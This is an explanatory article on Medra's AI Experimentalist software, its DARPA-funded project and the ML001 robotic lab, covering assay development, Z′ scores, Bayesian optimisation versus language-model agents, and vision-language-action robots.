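# Medra's AI Experimentalist and its DARPA-funded project

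## What did Medra announce in June 2026?

Medra is a San Francisco company that builds robotic laboratories for biology and the software that directs them. On 24 June 2026 it launched the AI Experimentalist, software that turns a research goal into an experimental plan, analyses the results and revises the plan. In the same press release it announced a project with funding from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US defence department's agency for high-risk research. The project will use the AI Experimentalist in Medra Lab 001 (ML001), a robotic laboratory the company opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Some accounts give a later date because outlets reprinted the release over several days. Simplify's *Medra*, a company profile, lists an Associated Press item of 24 June and an HPCwire copy of 26 June.

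The AI Experimentalist plans experiments and sends the plans to what Medra calls the Physical AI Lab, the robot arms, cameras, sensors and instruments that carry them out. Medra sells the two together as the Physical AI Scientist platform. According to Medra, the software handles every stage of an experiment, from reviewing the literature to refining the instructions for the next run, with little human intervention, while scientists keep control of the research goals. The DARPA project focuses on one part of this work, turning goals in ordinary language and lab instructions written for people into experiments that machines can run, measure and improve. Medra did not disclose the contract's value or length.

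Customers can use the software in a Physical AI Lab on their own premises, or they can send work to ML001 and follow it remotely. Medra described the projects at ML001 as "select closed-beta projects", meaning trials open only to chosen users before general release. The participants came from universities, drug companies and government, and included DARPA, according to Medra. Medra wrote that ML001 was "running and developing" tests in antibody discovery, protein engineering, gene editing and cell biology, so at least some of the activity was still preparation. It gave no price and no date for wider access.

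### Assays, protocols and closed loops

Most work in a wet lab (a laboratory that handles liquids, cells and chemicals) consists of assays, which are tests that measure a biological property. For instance, drug researchers often need to know whether an antibody binds its target. Antibodies are proteins that the immune system makes to latch on to foreign molecules, and drug companies design their own to latch on to proteins involved in disease.

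In a common form of the binding test, a technician fixes the target protein to the bottom of small wells in a plastic plate, adds the antibody, waits, and washes the wells. Any antibody that has bound stays behind. The technician then adds a second molecule that sticks to antibodies and carries a coloured or glowing label, and an instrument measures the signal from each well. A strong signal suggests binding. A blank well is harder to interpret, because the antibody may not bind, it may have fallen apart in storage, the wash may have been too harsh, or the sample may have been badly mixed.

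The protocol is the written instructions for all this: which liquids to use, how much of each, in what order, at what temperature and for how long. A new assay seldom works at the first attempt, so researchers change the conditions until it gives a clear and repeatable signal. This stage is called assay development, and Michelle Lee, Medra's founder and chief executive, said in the company's June release that it often takes months.

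Assay development is already a loop, since each result informs the next attempt. Ordinarily, a scientist looks at the result and decides what to change. When Medra and its competitors speak of a closed loop, they mean that software makes that decision and passes it to machines, which run the next experiment. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, the biomedical AI researcher Marinka Zitnik (2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but calls the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

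Biology labs have long used robots. Jason Kelly and three fellow graduate students at MIT started Ginkgo Bioworks nearly two decades ago to automate the hand-mixing and pipetting that genetic engineering required, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). Kelly, who now heads the company, told SynBioBeta that lab automation used to mean a machine one walked up to, or a workcell (a group of instruments around a robot) that could run "a specific protocol or two". Such a robot repeats fixed motions very well as long as every plate and tube is where the programmer expected it, but an engineer has to step in when the experiment changes.

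That rigidity has kept automation to a small part of the bench. *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab*, a Core Memory journalist's account of visiting ML001 at its opening, reports that standard automation can operate about five percent of bench instruments, because the rest have knobs, lids and handles meant for human hands. *How Medra built the largest autonomous lab in the United States* (Giguère, 2026), a post by Robotiq, which makes the grippers on Medra's robots, gives the same figure and adds that fixed tooling fails as soon as the workflow changes. Neither piece cites a survey, and Robotiq sells grippers, so the figure is best read as an industry rule of thumb.

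An autonomous lab differs from this in that its machines cope with more variety and its software chooses or adjusts the experiments. A laboratory could have either feature without the other, and Lee emphasises the software. In a February 2026 interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Medra raises $52M Series A to build autonomous AI scientists* (2026), she acknowledged that traditional equipment pipettes consistently and said Medra's advantage was reasoning about an experiment while it is under way. Medra is not alone in attempting this. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes round-the-clock laboratories working on everything from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. An autonomous lab can still need people. Core Memory observed that humans still unpacked the boxes and loaded the supplies at ML001's opening.

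### The bottleneck argument

Lee's case for Medra starts with the claim that AI models can now propose new drug molecules much faster than anyone can make and test them. A proposed molecule is worth little until someone makes and tests it, and the people who can do that have limited time. So, Lee said in Medra's June release, "the bottleneck in science is shifting toward the ability to validate those predictions".

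For example, the company Absci, which designs antibodies with AI, worked with the California Institute of Technology on an antibody against a deep crevice in HIV that the immune system's own antibodies could not reach. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that preliminary screening shows the antibody binds to several subtypes of the virus. Without that screening, Absci could not have told its promising sequence from a useless one.

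Lee adds that robots that only carry out instructions would ease the shortage of hands but would not shorten the months of assay development, because somebody still has to work out why a test failed and what to try next. If that work is left to a few scientists, a hundred robot arms will sit idle much of the time. Medra therefore wants software to take on the diagnosis as well, which is the reasoning behind the AI Experimentalist.

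A longer-term version of the argument concerns data. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that biologists had gathered over nearly fifty years. No such collection exists for most other questions in biology. Medra estimated in September 2025 that AlphaFold 2's training data came to 0.3% of what the largest AI models use, and Lee said that scientific models need a thousand times more data to match those models. The first figure implies a gap of roughly 330 times, and Medra did not explain either number. Protein structures and pages of web text are also hardly comparable units. The underlying point, that biological data must come from experiments and that experiments are slow, does not depend on these figures.

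Others in the field say much the same about testing, though some of them have a stake in it. Patrick Hsu, a Berkeley bioengineer and co-founder of the Arc Institute, a research institute in California, said in Medra's December 2025 funding announcement that AI models generate predictions far faster than laboratories can check them. In Scientist Live's *A look at Nuclera’s new antibody triage service*, Michael Chen, who runs the biotechnology company Nuclera, calls the cost of producing antibodies and validating their binding a key bottleneck, and Nuclera sells a service to relieve it. Zitnik makes a similar point by comparing biomedicine, where each test is slow and costly, with mathematics, where software can check a candidate solution at almost no cost. That has let methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates make progress on mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

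Zitnik also calls each test only partially informative, which weakens the argument. A binding test shows whether an antibody sticks to its target, but not whether the antibody is safe or whether blocking that target helps a patient. A laboratory could run ten times as many binding tests and still see the same share of its drug candidates fail in human trials. Medra blamed slow, manual early research for the 10 to 15 years and more than $2 billion it takes to develop a new medicine, but clinical trials account for a large part of both figures, and lab robots don't directly shorten those trials.

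Even if testing is the constraint, robot arms may not be the remedy. Researchers at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge adapted a DNA-sequencing machine to test antibodies, according to the lab's *New deep screening technique enables rapid discovery of high-affinity antibodies*. Billions of clusters of DNA on a single glass surface serve as templates for the antibodies, which the machine can then test in place. For a standard question such as binding, running the chemistry in parallel may work better than any number of robot arms. Medra's approach has more to offer where experiments vary from one customer to the next and nobody has built a dedicated machine.

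### From cell-culture boxes to ML001

Lee, who has a doctorate in robotics from Stanford, founded Medra in 2022. The Stanford eCorner talk *From Conviction to Company* (2023) introduces it as a maker of lab automation that uses robotics and computer vision, and does not mention software that reasons about science. Medra's product then was a standardised box for growing cells, which Lee hoped to sell unchanged to many laboratories, but every laboratory wanted the work done differently. Core Memory reports that Lee ended all the pilots in 2024 and rebuilt the hardware and software so that Medra could reconfigure them for each customer.

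The company stayed out of public view until September 2025, when it introduced the Continuous Science Platform, which combines robots and language models to run experiments. By then it had raised $11 million, according to Live Forever Club's *Medra bets on AI and robotics to automate the modern lab* (2025). On 11 December it announced a further $52 million in a round led by the investment firm Human Capital. Bloomberg Law's *Medra Raises $52 Million to Speed Drug Discovery With AI Robots* (2025) gives the total as $63 million and mentions a recent agreement with the drug company Genentech on early drug discovery. According to HLTH's *Medra Raises $52M, Partners With Genentech* (2025), the agreement would connect Medra's system to Genentech's laboratory records and machine-learning software, so that Genentech's predictions could go straight to the robots.

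Part of the new money was for Medra's own laboratory. *AI firm Medra grabs SoMa industrial lease for research lab* (Malone Méndez, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the company had leased a three-storey, 38,000-square-foot industrial building and planned to fill it with 100 robots. The building became ML001, and its opening was scheduled for 21 April. Medra's invitation called it the largest autonomous lab in the country, but the company is the only source for that ranking. Medra says it built the lab in 77 days. Its staff had grown from 15 in November to 45 by the opening, and Core Memory reported that five customers had experiments scheduled.

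### An earlier reasoning layer

The AI Experimentalist was a new name in June 2026, but Medra had been describing similar software for nine months. Its Continuous Science Platform of September 2025 had two parts, "Physical AI" and "Scientific AI". Physical AI operated the instruments. Medra wrote that Scientific AI analysed the robots' records together with laboratory notebooks and published papers, and suggested what to do next. The company already called this a closed loop. In December Medra said that Scientific AI interpreted results and "co-pilots protocol improvements", which implies that it worked with a scientist. On the same day, SiliconANGLE's *Medra, a developer of AI-powered lab robots and scientists* (2025) also credited Scientific AI with designing the experiments.

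By April 2026, according to Lee, the reasoning layer was working on customers' experiments. Core Memory calls it "the AI scientist" and describes it as an agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reacting to what they return. The agent diagnosed failed experiments and rewrote the protocol, with or without a human's approval, and Lee said it had rescued one customer's antibody-binding test. A week after the opening, Giguère wrote that ML001 reviewed the literature, designed experiments, ran them and decided what to try next. Two months later, Medra gave nearly the same list of functions for the AI Experimentalist. The old name still appears in Medra's *Scientific Operations*, a job advert for staff at ML001.

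The June release puts more emphasis on the beginning of the process. A scientist can now start from a broad research objective, and the software is supposed to produce the plan. In the September description, the software suggested the next action in work already under way. Medra did not compare the AI Experimentalist with Scientific AI, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the change is in the software rather than in how Medra presents it.

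## How does the AI Experimentalist plan and revise an experiment?

Medra lists five stages for the AI Experimentalist: reviewing the literature, designing the experiment, coordinating the wet-lab work, analysing the results and refining the protocol for the next run. The June release gives no technical description of any of them. Core Memory's April 2026 account of the software and Medra's September 2025 description of Scientific AI provide some detail, but both concern earlier versions.

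### From research goal to revised protocol

Suppose a scientist wants to know which of fifty new antibodies bind a certain protein. The AI Experimentalist uses that goal, stated in ordinary language, as the input to its literature review. A useful review would cover how other laboratories attached the same protein to a plate, which concentrations they used and what problems they had. Medra did not specify in the June release which collections of papers the software can search, or whether the scientist sees the review before the design begins.

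The design stage takes the goal and the background and produces what Medra calls an executable experimental plan. In the antibody example, the plan would have to list the samples, the conditions, the number of repeats and the controls, which are wells where the scientist already knows what result to expect. Customers can also bring their own predictions, as Genentech planned to do under its agreement with Medra. Core Memory reports that, for new customers, an agent also asks about the instruments, supplies and number of samples, builds a simulation of the set-up and runs the protocol virtually before any robot arm moves. A scientist could reject a bad plan at this point without using up any antibody, but neither Medra nor Core Memory mentions a required approval here.

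During coordination, the software passes the plan to the Physical AI Lab and receives measurements, images and a log of the robots' movements. It also has to time the steps. For example, if a plate has to sit for exactly an hour, the machine that washes it must be free when the hour ends. Core Memory reports that the system sends notifications, for example when a pipette misses a pick-up. Medra did not explain in the release how a remote customer would stop a run.

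The analysis stage combines the measurements with the robots' log. The log matters because a bad measurement can have several causes. If one row of wells gives a weak signal, the antibody in that row may be poor, or the robot may have washed the row late. A record of the timing can help distinguish these causes. The stage produces either an answer to the scientist's question or a diagnosis of why the test did not answer it.

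In the last stage, the AI Experimentalist uses the diagnosis to revise the protocol, which goes back to the robots. In the version of the system that Core Memory saw in April, human approval was optional at this stage. Medra has not said in its releases who decides whether to require approval, or whether some changes, such as one that would use up a scarce sample, always need it.

Medra promises scientists control over research goals, which is weaker than a right to approve each step. HLTH described the planned Genentech workflow as running "without human intervention". However, Medra still hires people for the same work. It has advertised for a *Scientist, Cell Biology & Antibody Engineering* to design, run and interpret antibody screens, from the first rough sorting of candidates to their confirmation by other methods.

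### The harness, the agents and the models

In the June release, Medra wrote that the platform has a "model-agnostic agentic harness" and a "multi-agent architecture". A language model by itself only takes in and returns text, and the harness is the software around it that lets it act. Kimberly Powell, NVIDIA's vice president of healthcare, compared a harness to an operating system (Buntz, 2026, *NVIDIA Announces BioNeMo Agent Toolkit with traction from nearly 50 partners*). It connects the models to the right tools, tracks the workflow, stores a record of earlier steps and enforces rules about what the agent may do. For example, if a model proposes doubling an antibody's concentration, the harness could check the proposal against a limit, send it to the robots and return the measurements to the model. Any option to hold changes for human approval would normally be part of the harness too.

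"Model-agnostic" means that Medra can replace the model without rebuilding everything around it, so it can adopt a better model soon after one appears. But a new model may diagnose a failed test differently from the old one, so a customer cannot assume that results with one model will hold for the next.

A multi-agent architecture divides the work among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. One might search papers while another analyses the plate data and a third checks the plan for mistakes. Each agent handles less material, but an error by one can pass unnoticed to the others. Medra did not give the number of agents or their jobs, but it wrote that the platform can combine leading general-purpose AI with "scientific agents and prediction models". Prediction models are specialised programs, such as those that compute a protein's shape from its sequence.

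Some of these components may come from NVIDIA. On 23 June 2026, the day before Medra's launch, NVIDIA announced the BioNeMo Agent Toolkit, a collection of software for AI agents that work on biology and chemistry. NVIDIA (2026) named Medra among the automation companies connecting their systems with "computational discovery powered by BioNeMo skills", but did not say which parts of the toolkit Medra uses.

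The toolkit includes Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of openly available language models, which can do an agent's general reasoning. BioNeMo supplies the specialised models, which predict protein structures, estimate how a small molecule fits into a protein, generate new molecules and design protein sequences. The toolkit also includes OpenShell, a controlled environment where an agent can run programs.

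A general-purpose agent may know that it needs a protein's structure without knowing which program to use or how to format the request. A BioNeMo "skill" is documentation that gives the agent this information, including a model's purpose, required inputs, expected output and the ways it can fail. NVIDIA tested the skills with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to its technical guide, *Build an AI Scientist for Life Science Discovery*, an agent with the skills passed about twice as many checks per token (the unit of text that language models process) as one without them. The checks covered individual steps of a computing task, so the result shows that agents with skills use the software more efficiently, but not whether the predictions would hold up in a laboratory test.

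These tools all run on a computer. They could help choose which of fifty antibodies to test first, but they do not diagnose a wash that is too harsh. NVIDIA's announcement also does not show which model Medra uses for reasoning, because the toolkit works with agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or NVIDIA, or on a company's own model (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Lila Sciences, one of Medra's competitors, wrote in *Building the agent driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit* that its agents use tools powered by Nemotron for literature review, models trained on its own laboratory's data, and BioNeMo models for predicting how molecules will perform. Medra gave no comparable breakdown at its launch. It did not identify the model that reads the papers or the one that diagnoses failures. Nor did it explain what happens when agents disagree, when the software should abandon an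 approach, or how the software chooses the next experiment, the decision that assay development mostly depends on.

### Why assay development takes months

A researcher running a binding test can vary many settings, including the amount of target protein on the plate, the concentration of the antibody, how long the two spend together, the temperature and the number of washes. If only these five vary, with four levels each, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Measuring each combination three times takes 3,072 wells, which fills eight standard 384-well plates and leaves no room for controls. A sixth setting with four levels would raise the total to 32 plates.

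A laboratory with a hundred robot arms can easily handle eight plates, but some assays take months because one pass through the grid isn't enough. All the wells on a plate usually share a temperature, so the combinations don't fit neatly onto eight plates. The best concentration may not be among the four that the researcher chose. The problem may also come from something other than the five settings, such as a damaged batch of protein, which can take weeks to replace. Each round also has to wait for the previous round's results.

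Researchers often save effort by changing one setting at a time. With five settings at four levels each, they need to test only 16 conditions, the starting point plus three alternatives for each setting. But this method doesn't test combinations of changes. If a longer incubation helps only at a lower temperature, a researcher who tries each change separately will conclude that neither works.

This kind of work is slow in other fields too. For *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design*, Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues (2026) asked a professional food scientist to develop a plant-based yoghurt that matched four sensory targets. The scientist could prepare several recipes at once but chose to make one at a time, tasting each before deciding what to change. The scientist made 29 attempts in about 40 hours and abandoned 19 of them.

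Researchers also need a way to tell when an assay is good enough. A common measure is the Z′ score (pronounced "Z prime"), which compares two sets of controls. Positive controls should give a strong signal, for instance because they contain an antibody that is known to bind. Negative controls should give almost none. The score is:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σp + σn) / |μp − μn|

Here μp and μn are the average signals of the positive and negative controls, and σp and σn are their standard deviations, which measure how much the signal varies from well to well. Suppose the positive controls average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 60, and the negative controls average 200 with a standard deviation of 40. The score is 1 − 3(60 + 40)/(1,000 − 200), or 0.625.

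Nearly all positive wells should read above 820, three standard deviations below their average, and nearly all negative wells should read below 320. The gap between these two values is 500, which is 62.5% of the distance between the averages. If a well reads 900, the researcher can be fairly confident that something bound.

If the positive average falls to 400 and nothing else changes, the score becomes 1 − 300/200, or −0.5. Positive wells can then read as low as 220 and negative wells as high as 320, so a reading of 270 could come from either.

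A perfect assay would score 1. *Facile high-throughput forward chemical genetic screening*, a study of gene activity in plants, counts a score above 0.5 as excellent and one between 0 and 0.5 as acceptable. *A Novel High-Throughput Screening Platform Identifies Itaconate Derivatives from Marine Penicillium antarcticum* uses a stricter standard, with 0.5 as the threshold to reach at every step of developing the assay and the score calculated again on every plate screened. An assay can stop working over time, and software that develops assays would need to watch for this too.

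A robot can raise the score by pipetting more precisely, which lowers the standard deviations. In the failed example, with averages of 400 and 200, the two deviations would have to add up to about 33 instead of 100 for the score to reach 0.5. A change in the chemistry that doubled the positive average to 800 would also bring the score to 0.5, with no improvement in precision. This supports Lee's argument that robotic execution is not enough, because someone or something has to find that change.

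A Z′ score covers only the controls, so a good score doesn't guarantee a good assay. The new antibodies may behave differently, for instance by sticking to the plastic. Medra did not say in June which score, if any, the AI Experimentalist uses to judge an assay.

### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for searching a large set of conditions with few experiments. It fits a statistical model to the results so far. For each untested condition, the model predicts the signal and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A formula combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the next experiment tests the condition with the highest score.

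One common formula adds twice the uncertainty to the prediction. Suppose condition A has a predicted signal of 700 with an uncertainty of 20, and condition B has a predicted signal of 600 with an uncertainty of 100. A scores 740 and B scores 800, so the method tests B. B's signal will probably be weaker than A's, but it could be much stronger, and testing B will improve the model more.

Bayesian optimisation uses data efficiently, but it needs many more experiments as the number of settings grows, and it searches only the settings someone has listed. It also uses no chemical knowledge beyond what a person builds in.

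A language model can work more like a scientist by reading the protocol and results, identifying what might have gone wrong and proposing a test. It may suggest a setting that nobody had listed, or flag a strange result as a possible sign of a broken instrument. However, it does not automatically calculate its uncertainty, and a plausible explanation may lead it to overlook better ones.

Medra said that Scientific AI relied on "reasoning models" for its suggestions. In June, the company did not say whether the AI Experimentalist chooses experiments the same way, by statistical optimisation, or by a combination of the two. Research on other systems shows what each method is good at.

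#### Do language models learn from results?

An agent that ignores its results is no use for developing an assay, however much biology it knows. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) found this problem in language models given tasks such as choosing which genes to disrupt. The models performed just as well when the outcomes were shuffled to make the feedback meaningless, and classical statistical methods consistently beat them.

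Newer models have done better. In *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), the French-American biotechnology company Owkin tested agents on existing data about roughly 8,000 genes. The agents chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, looking for those that changed a particular feature of a cell when disabled. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 20.4 such genes without feedback, 29.3 with feedback, and 31.4 with feedback and extra information about how the cells had changed. It did worse with shuffled feedback than with none, which is good evidence that it was learning from the real results. The previous version of the model, Sonnet 4.5, barely gained from feedback, partly because it kept choosing genes that were not on the list. The choice of model can therefore matter a great deal for a model-agnostic product like Medra's.

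A Bayesian optimiser in the same experiment found only 19.5 genes, but the comparison was probably unfair. The optimiser treated genes as similar if their proteins interact, and Owkin acknowledged that such genes do not necessarily have similar effects on a cell's appearance. The feedback was also instant and free of noise, unlike in a wet lab.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison of five language models with published statistical methods, using seven datasets covering proteins, chemical reactions and materials. The models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but none was reliably better on average. Chemical knowledge usually helped but sometimes hurt performance. For instance, GPT-5.4 favoured one class of amino acids when given the name of a particular protein, although that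 class gave worse results on average.

The models in this study reacted too strongly to new data and kept choosing candidates close to those they had already seen. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, yet they avoided the parts of the search space where they had most to learn. Telling them to explore made no difference, but giving them a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty helped somewhat. They explored much more when Akke and colleagues removed the past results from the prompt, so that the models could learn from the data only through the tool, although this did not clearly improve their overall scores.

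This tendency may also explain what Gupta and colleagues saw. If a model stays close to the candidates already tested, shuffling their outcomes changes its choices less than expected, because the candidates themselves remain the same. In assay development, an agent with this tendency could spend weeks making small adjustments to a protocol that needs a different approach.

#### Noise, and the case for combining methods

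Repeated measurements of the same antibody rarely agree exactly, so a method for developing assays has to cope with noise. Thomas and colleagues tested how well two methods do this on 24 tasks that involved matching the nutrients of an animal product with plant ingredients. Claude Opus 4.7 either proposed every recipe itself or chose the ingredients once, after which Bayesian optimisation adjusted the amounts. Each method had ten batches of three recipes.

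With noisy measurements, the combined method ended at an average distance of 0.48 from the target, and the language model alone ended at 0.68. The language model stopped improving after the first batch, and telling it how noisy the measurements were did not help. Without noise, the gap was smaller (0.34 versus 0.44). Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, matched the combined method without noise. With noise, GPT-6.1 Sol did clearly worse than the combined method, and the difference for Gemini was too small to be conclusive.

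The gap arose because most of the error in the models' first recipes came from the amounts, not the choice of ingredients. Thomas and colleagues concluded that language models are most reliable at choosing what to vary and Bayesian optimisation at deciding by how much. They also let three agents write and run code, so the agents could have set up the optimisation themselves. None did, even when told that the necessary software was installed. A company that wants the combined method therefore has to build it into the harness.

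The same team used the combined method to make real yoghurt. It reached a score of 0.992, where 1 is an exact match, while the food scientist reached 0.867 from the same starting recipe. But this was a single run, and the method had 30 recipes tasted while the scientist had only ten, which favours the method because the best of 30 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of ten. The method had also already scored 0.917 before the optimisation began, with a first batch of recipes spread across the possible amounts, so the choice of ingredients accounted for much of the gain.

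Agents have outperformed a standard optimisation method in physical experiments elsewhere. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), an automated system mixed liquids to match target colours. For two colours, the agent needed 52% and 32% fewer attempts than Bayesian optimisation. It matched a third within 11 attempts, while the optimiser had still not matched it after 48. The agent wrote its own statistical models and switched between them as data came in, so the experiment did not compare reasoning alone with statistics. Each method had only one run per colour, so some of the difference could be luck.

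Drug formulation is closer to Medra's work. *Evidence-Grounded Agentic Formulation Development in an Autonomous Laboratory* (Bannigan, 2026) compared methods for finding mixtures that help the body absorb paclitaxel, a cancer drug that dissolves poorly. Half of the mixtures an agent chose performed well, against 17% for an earlier statistical system and 2% for a conventional plan of experiments. The agent's best mixture was about as good as the statistical system's best. Access to the laboratory's own records accounted for part of the agent's higher success rate, and raised average performance by 34% in a separate test. Medra may gain a similar advantage. Core Memory reports that customers own their experimental data but Medra keeps the process knowledge, such as which mixing times gave good results.

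An agent can also supervise an optimiser instead of competing with it. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a language model sets up the Bayesian optimisation and steps in only when something needs interpretation. The researchers used this system to adjust a liquid so that its droplets would meet a surface at 65 degrees. Part-way through, the agent noticed and corrected a measurement failure. The angle fell from 71.4 to 67.8 degrees, still outside the permitted range. The agent concluded that the available ingredients probably could not reach the target, whereas an optimiser alone would have kept searching.

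For assay development, the evidence points towards using Bayesian optimisation and language models at different stages. Bayesian optimisation is well suited to adjusting concentrations and times once an assay gives some signal. When every well reads zero, it has almost no information to guide it, because no condition looks better than any other. Someone then has to think of a cause that hasn't been considered, and a language model may be able to help.

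### The antibody test that read zero

In Lee's main example of the software at work, as Core Memory tells it, a customer wanted to know whether its antibodies would bind to a target protein, and the test showed zero binding. The agent narrowed the possible causes to two hypotheses and designed a test to distinguish them. It then proposed vortexing the sample, which means shaking it rapidly by machine to mix it, partway through the protocol. Binding rose to more than 70%. According to Core Memory, no automation engineer took part, and the customer needed only a chat interface and a robot arm.

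The account predates the June launch, so it is about the earlier software. It also relies on the word of Lee, who heads the company and chose to describe a success. Lee gave no figure for how often the agent fails to rescue an assay.

The account leaves out most of what a biologist would need to judge it, including which antibodies and target were used, what the two hypotheses were, the number of repeats, how long the work took, and whether a person approved the new step. The main result is also ambiguous, since "seventy percent" could mean that 70% of the antibodies bound or that the signal reached 70% of some reference value.

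The missing controls matter most because shaking could raise the signal without any real binding. It can bring antibodies into contact with their target, but it can also make proteins clump together or stick where they should not. Suppose the positive and negative wells both read 200 before vortexing, then rose to 1,000 and 900 respectively. The signal would be five times as strong, but with the standard deviations from the earlier example, the Z′ score would be 1 − 300/100, or −2, and the assay would still be useless. Negative controls that stayed low after vortexing would largely remove this worry.

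Good controls would show that the new step worked, but not why. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, makes the general point that an assay shows whether a result occurred but does not test the language model's explanation for it. In Lee's example, vortexing may have stirred up antibody that had settled at the bottom of a tube, broken up clumps, or given the antibody a little longer to bind. Replacing the vortexing with a pause of the same length would test the last possibility.

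## How do the robots in ML001 carry out an experiment?

Medra gives only an outline of ML001 in its press releases, so most of what is known about the work inside comes from Core Memory's visit when the lab opened in April 2026. About a hundred robot arms stood on the third floor, each beside a different instrument. A small mobile robot circled the room and brought them supplies.

### From a customer's request to the bench

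For a new customer, the agent that asks about the job builds its simulation from a JSON file, which stores names and values as plain text. For an antibody-binding test, the file might list a pipetting station, a plate washer and a plate reader, and their positions.

The software then looks for a good layout and tries the protocol in the simulation. This run could show that an arm can't reach the back of the washer, or that two plates need the reader at the same time. It could not show whether an antibody will bind, because that depends on chemistry.

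Medra needs this stage because more than 85% of its customers ask for something it has never done, according to Core Memory. Medra uses the same kind of arm and the same software throughout, so it only has to change the arrangement and the instructions for a new job.

Once the real run starts, one arm might pipette the antibody into a plate, a second load the washer and a third put the plate in the reader. The mobile robot keeps them stocked with racks of tips, sealed plates and labelled bags. In April, the visitor noticed chairs still turning after the robot had bumped them on its last lap.

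The arms also work at night and at weekends. A technician works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an instrument that never stops could do roughly four times as much if there are enough jobs in the queue and enough supplies on the benches.

### Using instruments made for hands

The arms are ordinary industrial products from a manufacturer that also supplies Toyota's factories. TBPN Digest's summary of Lee's February interview describes Medra's approach as running its own AI on off-the-shelf hardware. The gripper is also a standard part, Robotiq's two-fingered 2F-140. According to Giguère, it can hold tubes, plates and pipettes without a change of tool, and it adjusts its force for delicate objects.

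Each arm has a camera near its gripper, and each bench has one too. Core Memory also mentions nine different sensors but doesn't list them or make clear whether every arm has all nine. Live Forever Club reported in 2025 that the robots can read an instrument's screen with the cameras and push its buttons with their arms. A robot can therefore use an instrument that has no digital connection.

The cameras matter when a robot loads a centrifuge, which spins tubes very fast to separate their contents. The tubes sit in slots around a rotor, and a tube on one side needs an equal weight opposite, or the machine shakes and may damage itself. The rotor on an ordinary bench centrifuge can stop at any angle, so a robot that repeats fixed motions would miss the slots. Medra's software finds the rotor's angle from the wrist camera's image. If a six-slot rotor has one slot at 20 degrees, the others are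 at 80, 140, 200, 260 and 320, and a pair of tubes could go in at 20 and 200. The camera cannot weigh the tubes, so the software also needs the volume of liquid in each one.

Pipetting can also go wrong when an arm picks up a fresh plastic tip. The arm pushes the end of the pipette into the tip, which sometimes doesn't catch. If the robot didn't notice, it would carry on without a tip and leave a row of wells empty, which might later look like a row of antibodies that don't bind. Medra's system detects the failure and sends a notification, but somebody or something still has to respond. Core Memory does not report whether the arm tries again by itself.

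### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "close the lid", and produces the robot's movements directly. It learns to do this from many recorded examples of robots performing tasks. A conventional robot instead follows coordinates that an engineer has programmed.

Lee told TBPN that Medra uses models of this type, and Giguère calls Medra's version a "Vision-Language-Lab-Action model". Medra did not explain in its June release how the model works or what the word "Lab" adds. A research model called LabVLA illustrates how such a system can work. According to ZJUNLP, which built it, LabVLA combines the images and the instruction with the robot's current state, such as its joint positions, and then produces a short sequence of movements.

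The group started with Qwen3-VL, an existing model that processes pictures and text, and trained it in two stages on examples from simulated laboratories. In the first stage, the model learned to predict coded movements, much as a language model predicts words. In the second, an added component learned to turn the model's representation of the scene into smooth, continuous motion.

*LabVLA* reports an average success rate of 71.1% on a simulated set of laboratory tasks, and 70.0% when conditions differed from those in training. The next-best model scored 7.8 and 6.8 percentage points lower. These rates would be far too low for an unattended experiment. A protocol of five such tasks, each with a 71.1% chance of success, would succeed only about 18% of the time.

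Noticing mistakes makes a large difference. If the robot detected every failure and retried each failed task once, each task would succeed about 92% of the time and the whole run about 65%. A third attempt would raise the rate for the whole run to about 88%. This assumes that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt and that the failure did no harm, which is reasonable for a missed tip but not for a spilled sample. Medra's robots may do much better than LabVLA, since the company can train its models on its own arms and instruments, but it gave no success rates in its September 2025 or June 2026 releases.

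People in the field seem to expect error detection to mature first. The essay *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, published in February 2026, draws on conversations with Lee and more than a dozen others and on a visit to Medra's office. At the office, the author watched an arm take a sample from a centrifuge, open the cap and transfer the contents. The author concluded that robots that notice and correct a badly seated tip were "quite close", but robots that could be trusted with every step of a protocol were far off. Laboratory work looks very different from the tasks most robot models train on, such as folding laundry. The essay warned that this judgement might be out of date within a year.

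### What the robots record, and who owns it

Medra's system logs the angle and depth of every pipette tip and the time between one liquid and the next. In its September 2025 release, Medra said the system also captured images and logged every motion, and called the resulting records "Infra-data".

Written protocols leave most of this out. A protocol may include an instruction to mix a sample gently, and an experienced scientist knows what "gently" means for that particular sample. That knowledge is usually lost when the scientist leaves. A robot's log would preserve the exact movement. "The robots just capture exactly what they do," Lee told Core Memory.

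A log of movements doesn't by itself explain a result. If every arm lowers its tip to the same depth, the log can't show whether depth matters. Someone has to vary the depth, by accident or on purpose, and compare the results. The log also covers only what the robots did, so it captures an expert's technique only if the robots find or copy it. Lee said scientists use smell, among other things, to judge a reaction, and a record of tip angles doesn't capture smell.

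These records contain both customers' experimental data and Medra's process knowledge. The sequences, targets and candidate molecules belong to the customer, while Medra can use details such as a successful pipette angle on later jobs. Lee compares Medra to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms. TSMC also serves competing customers and gets better at manufacturing with each order.

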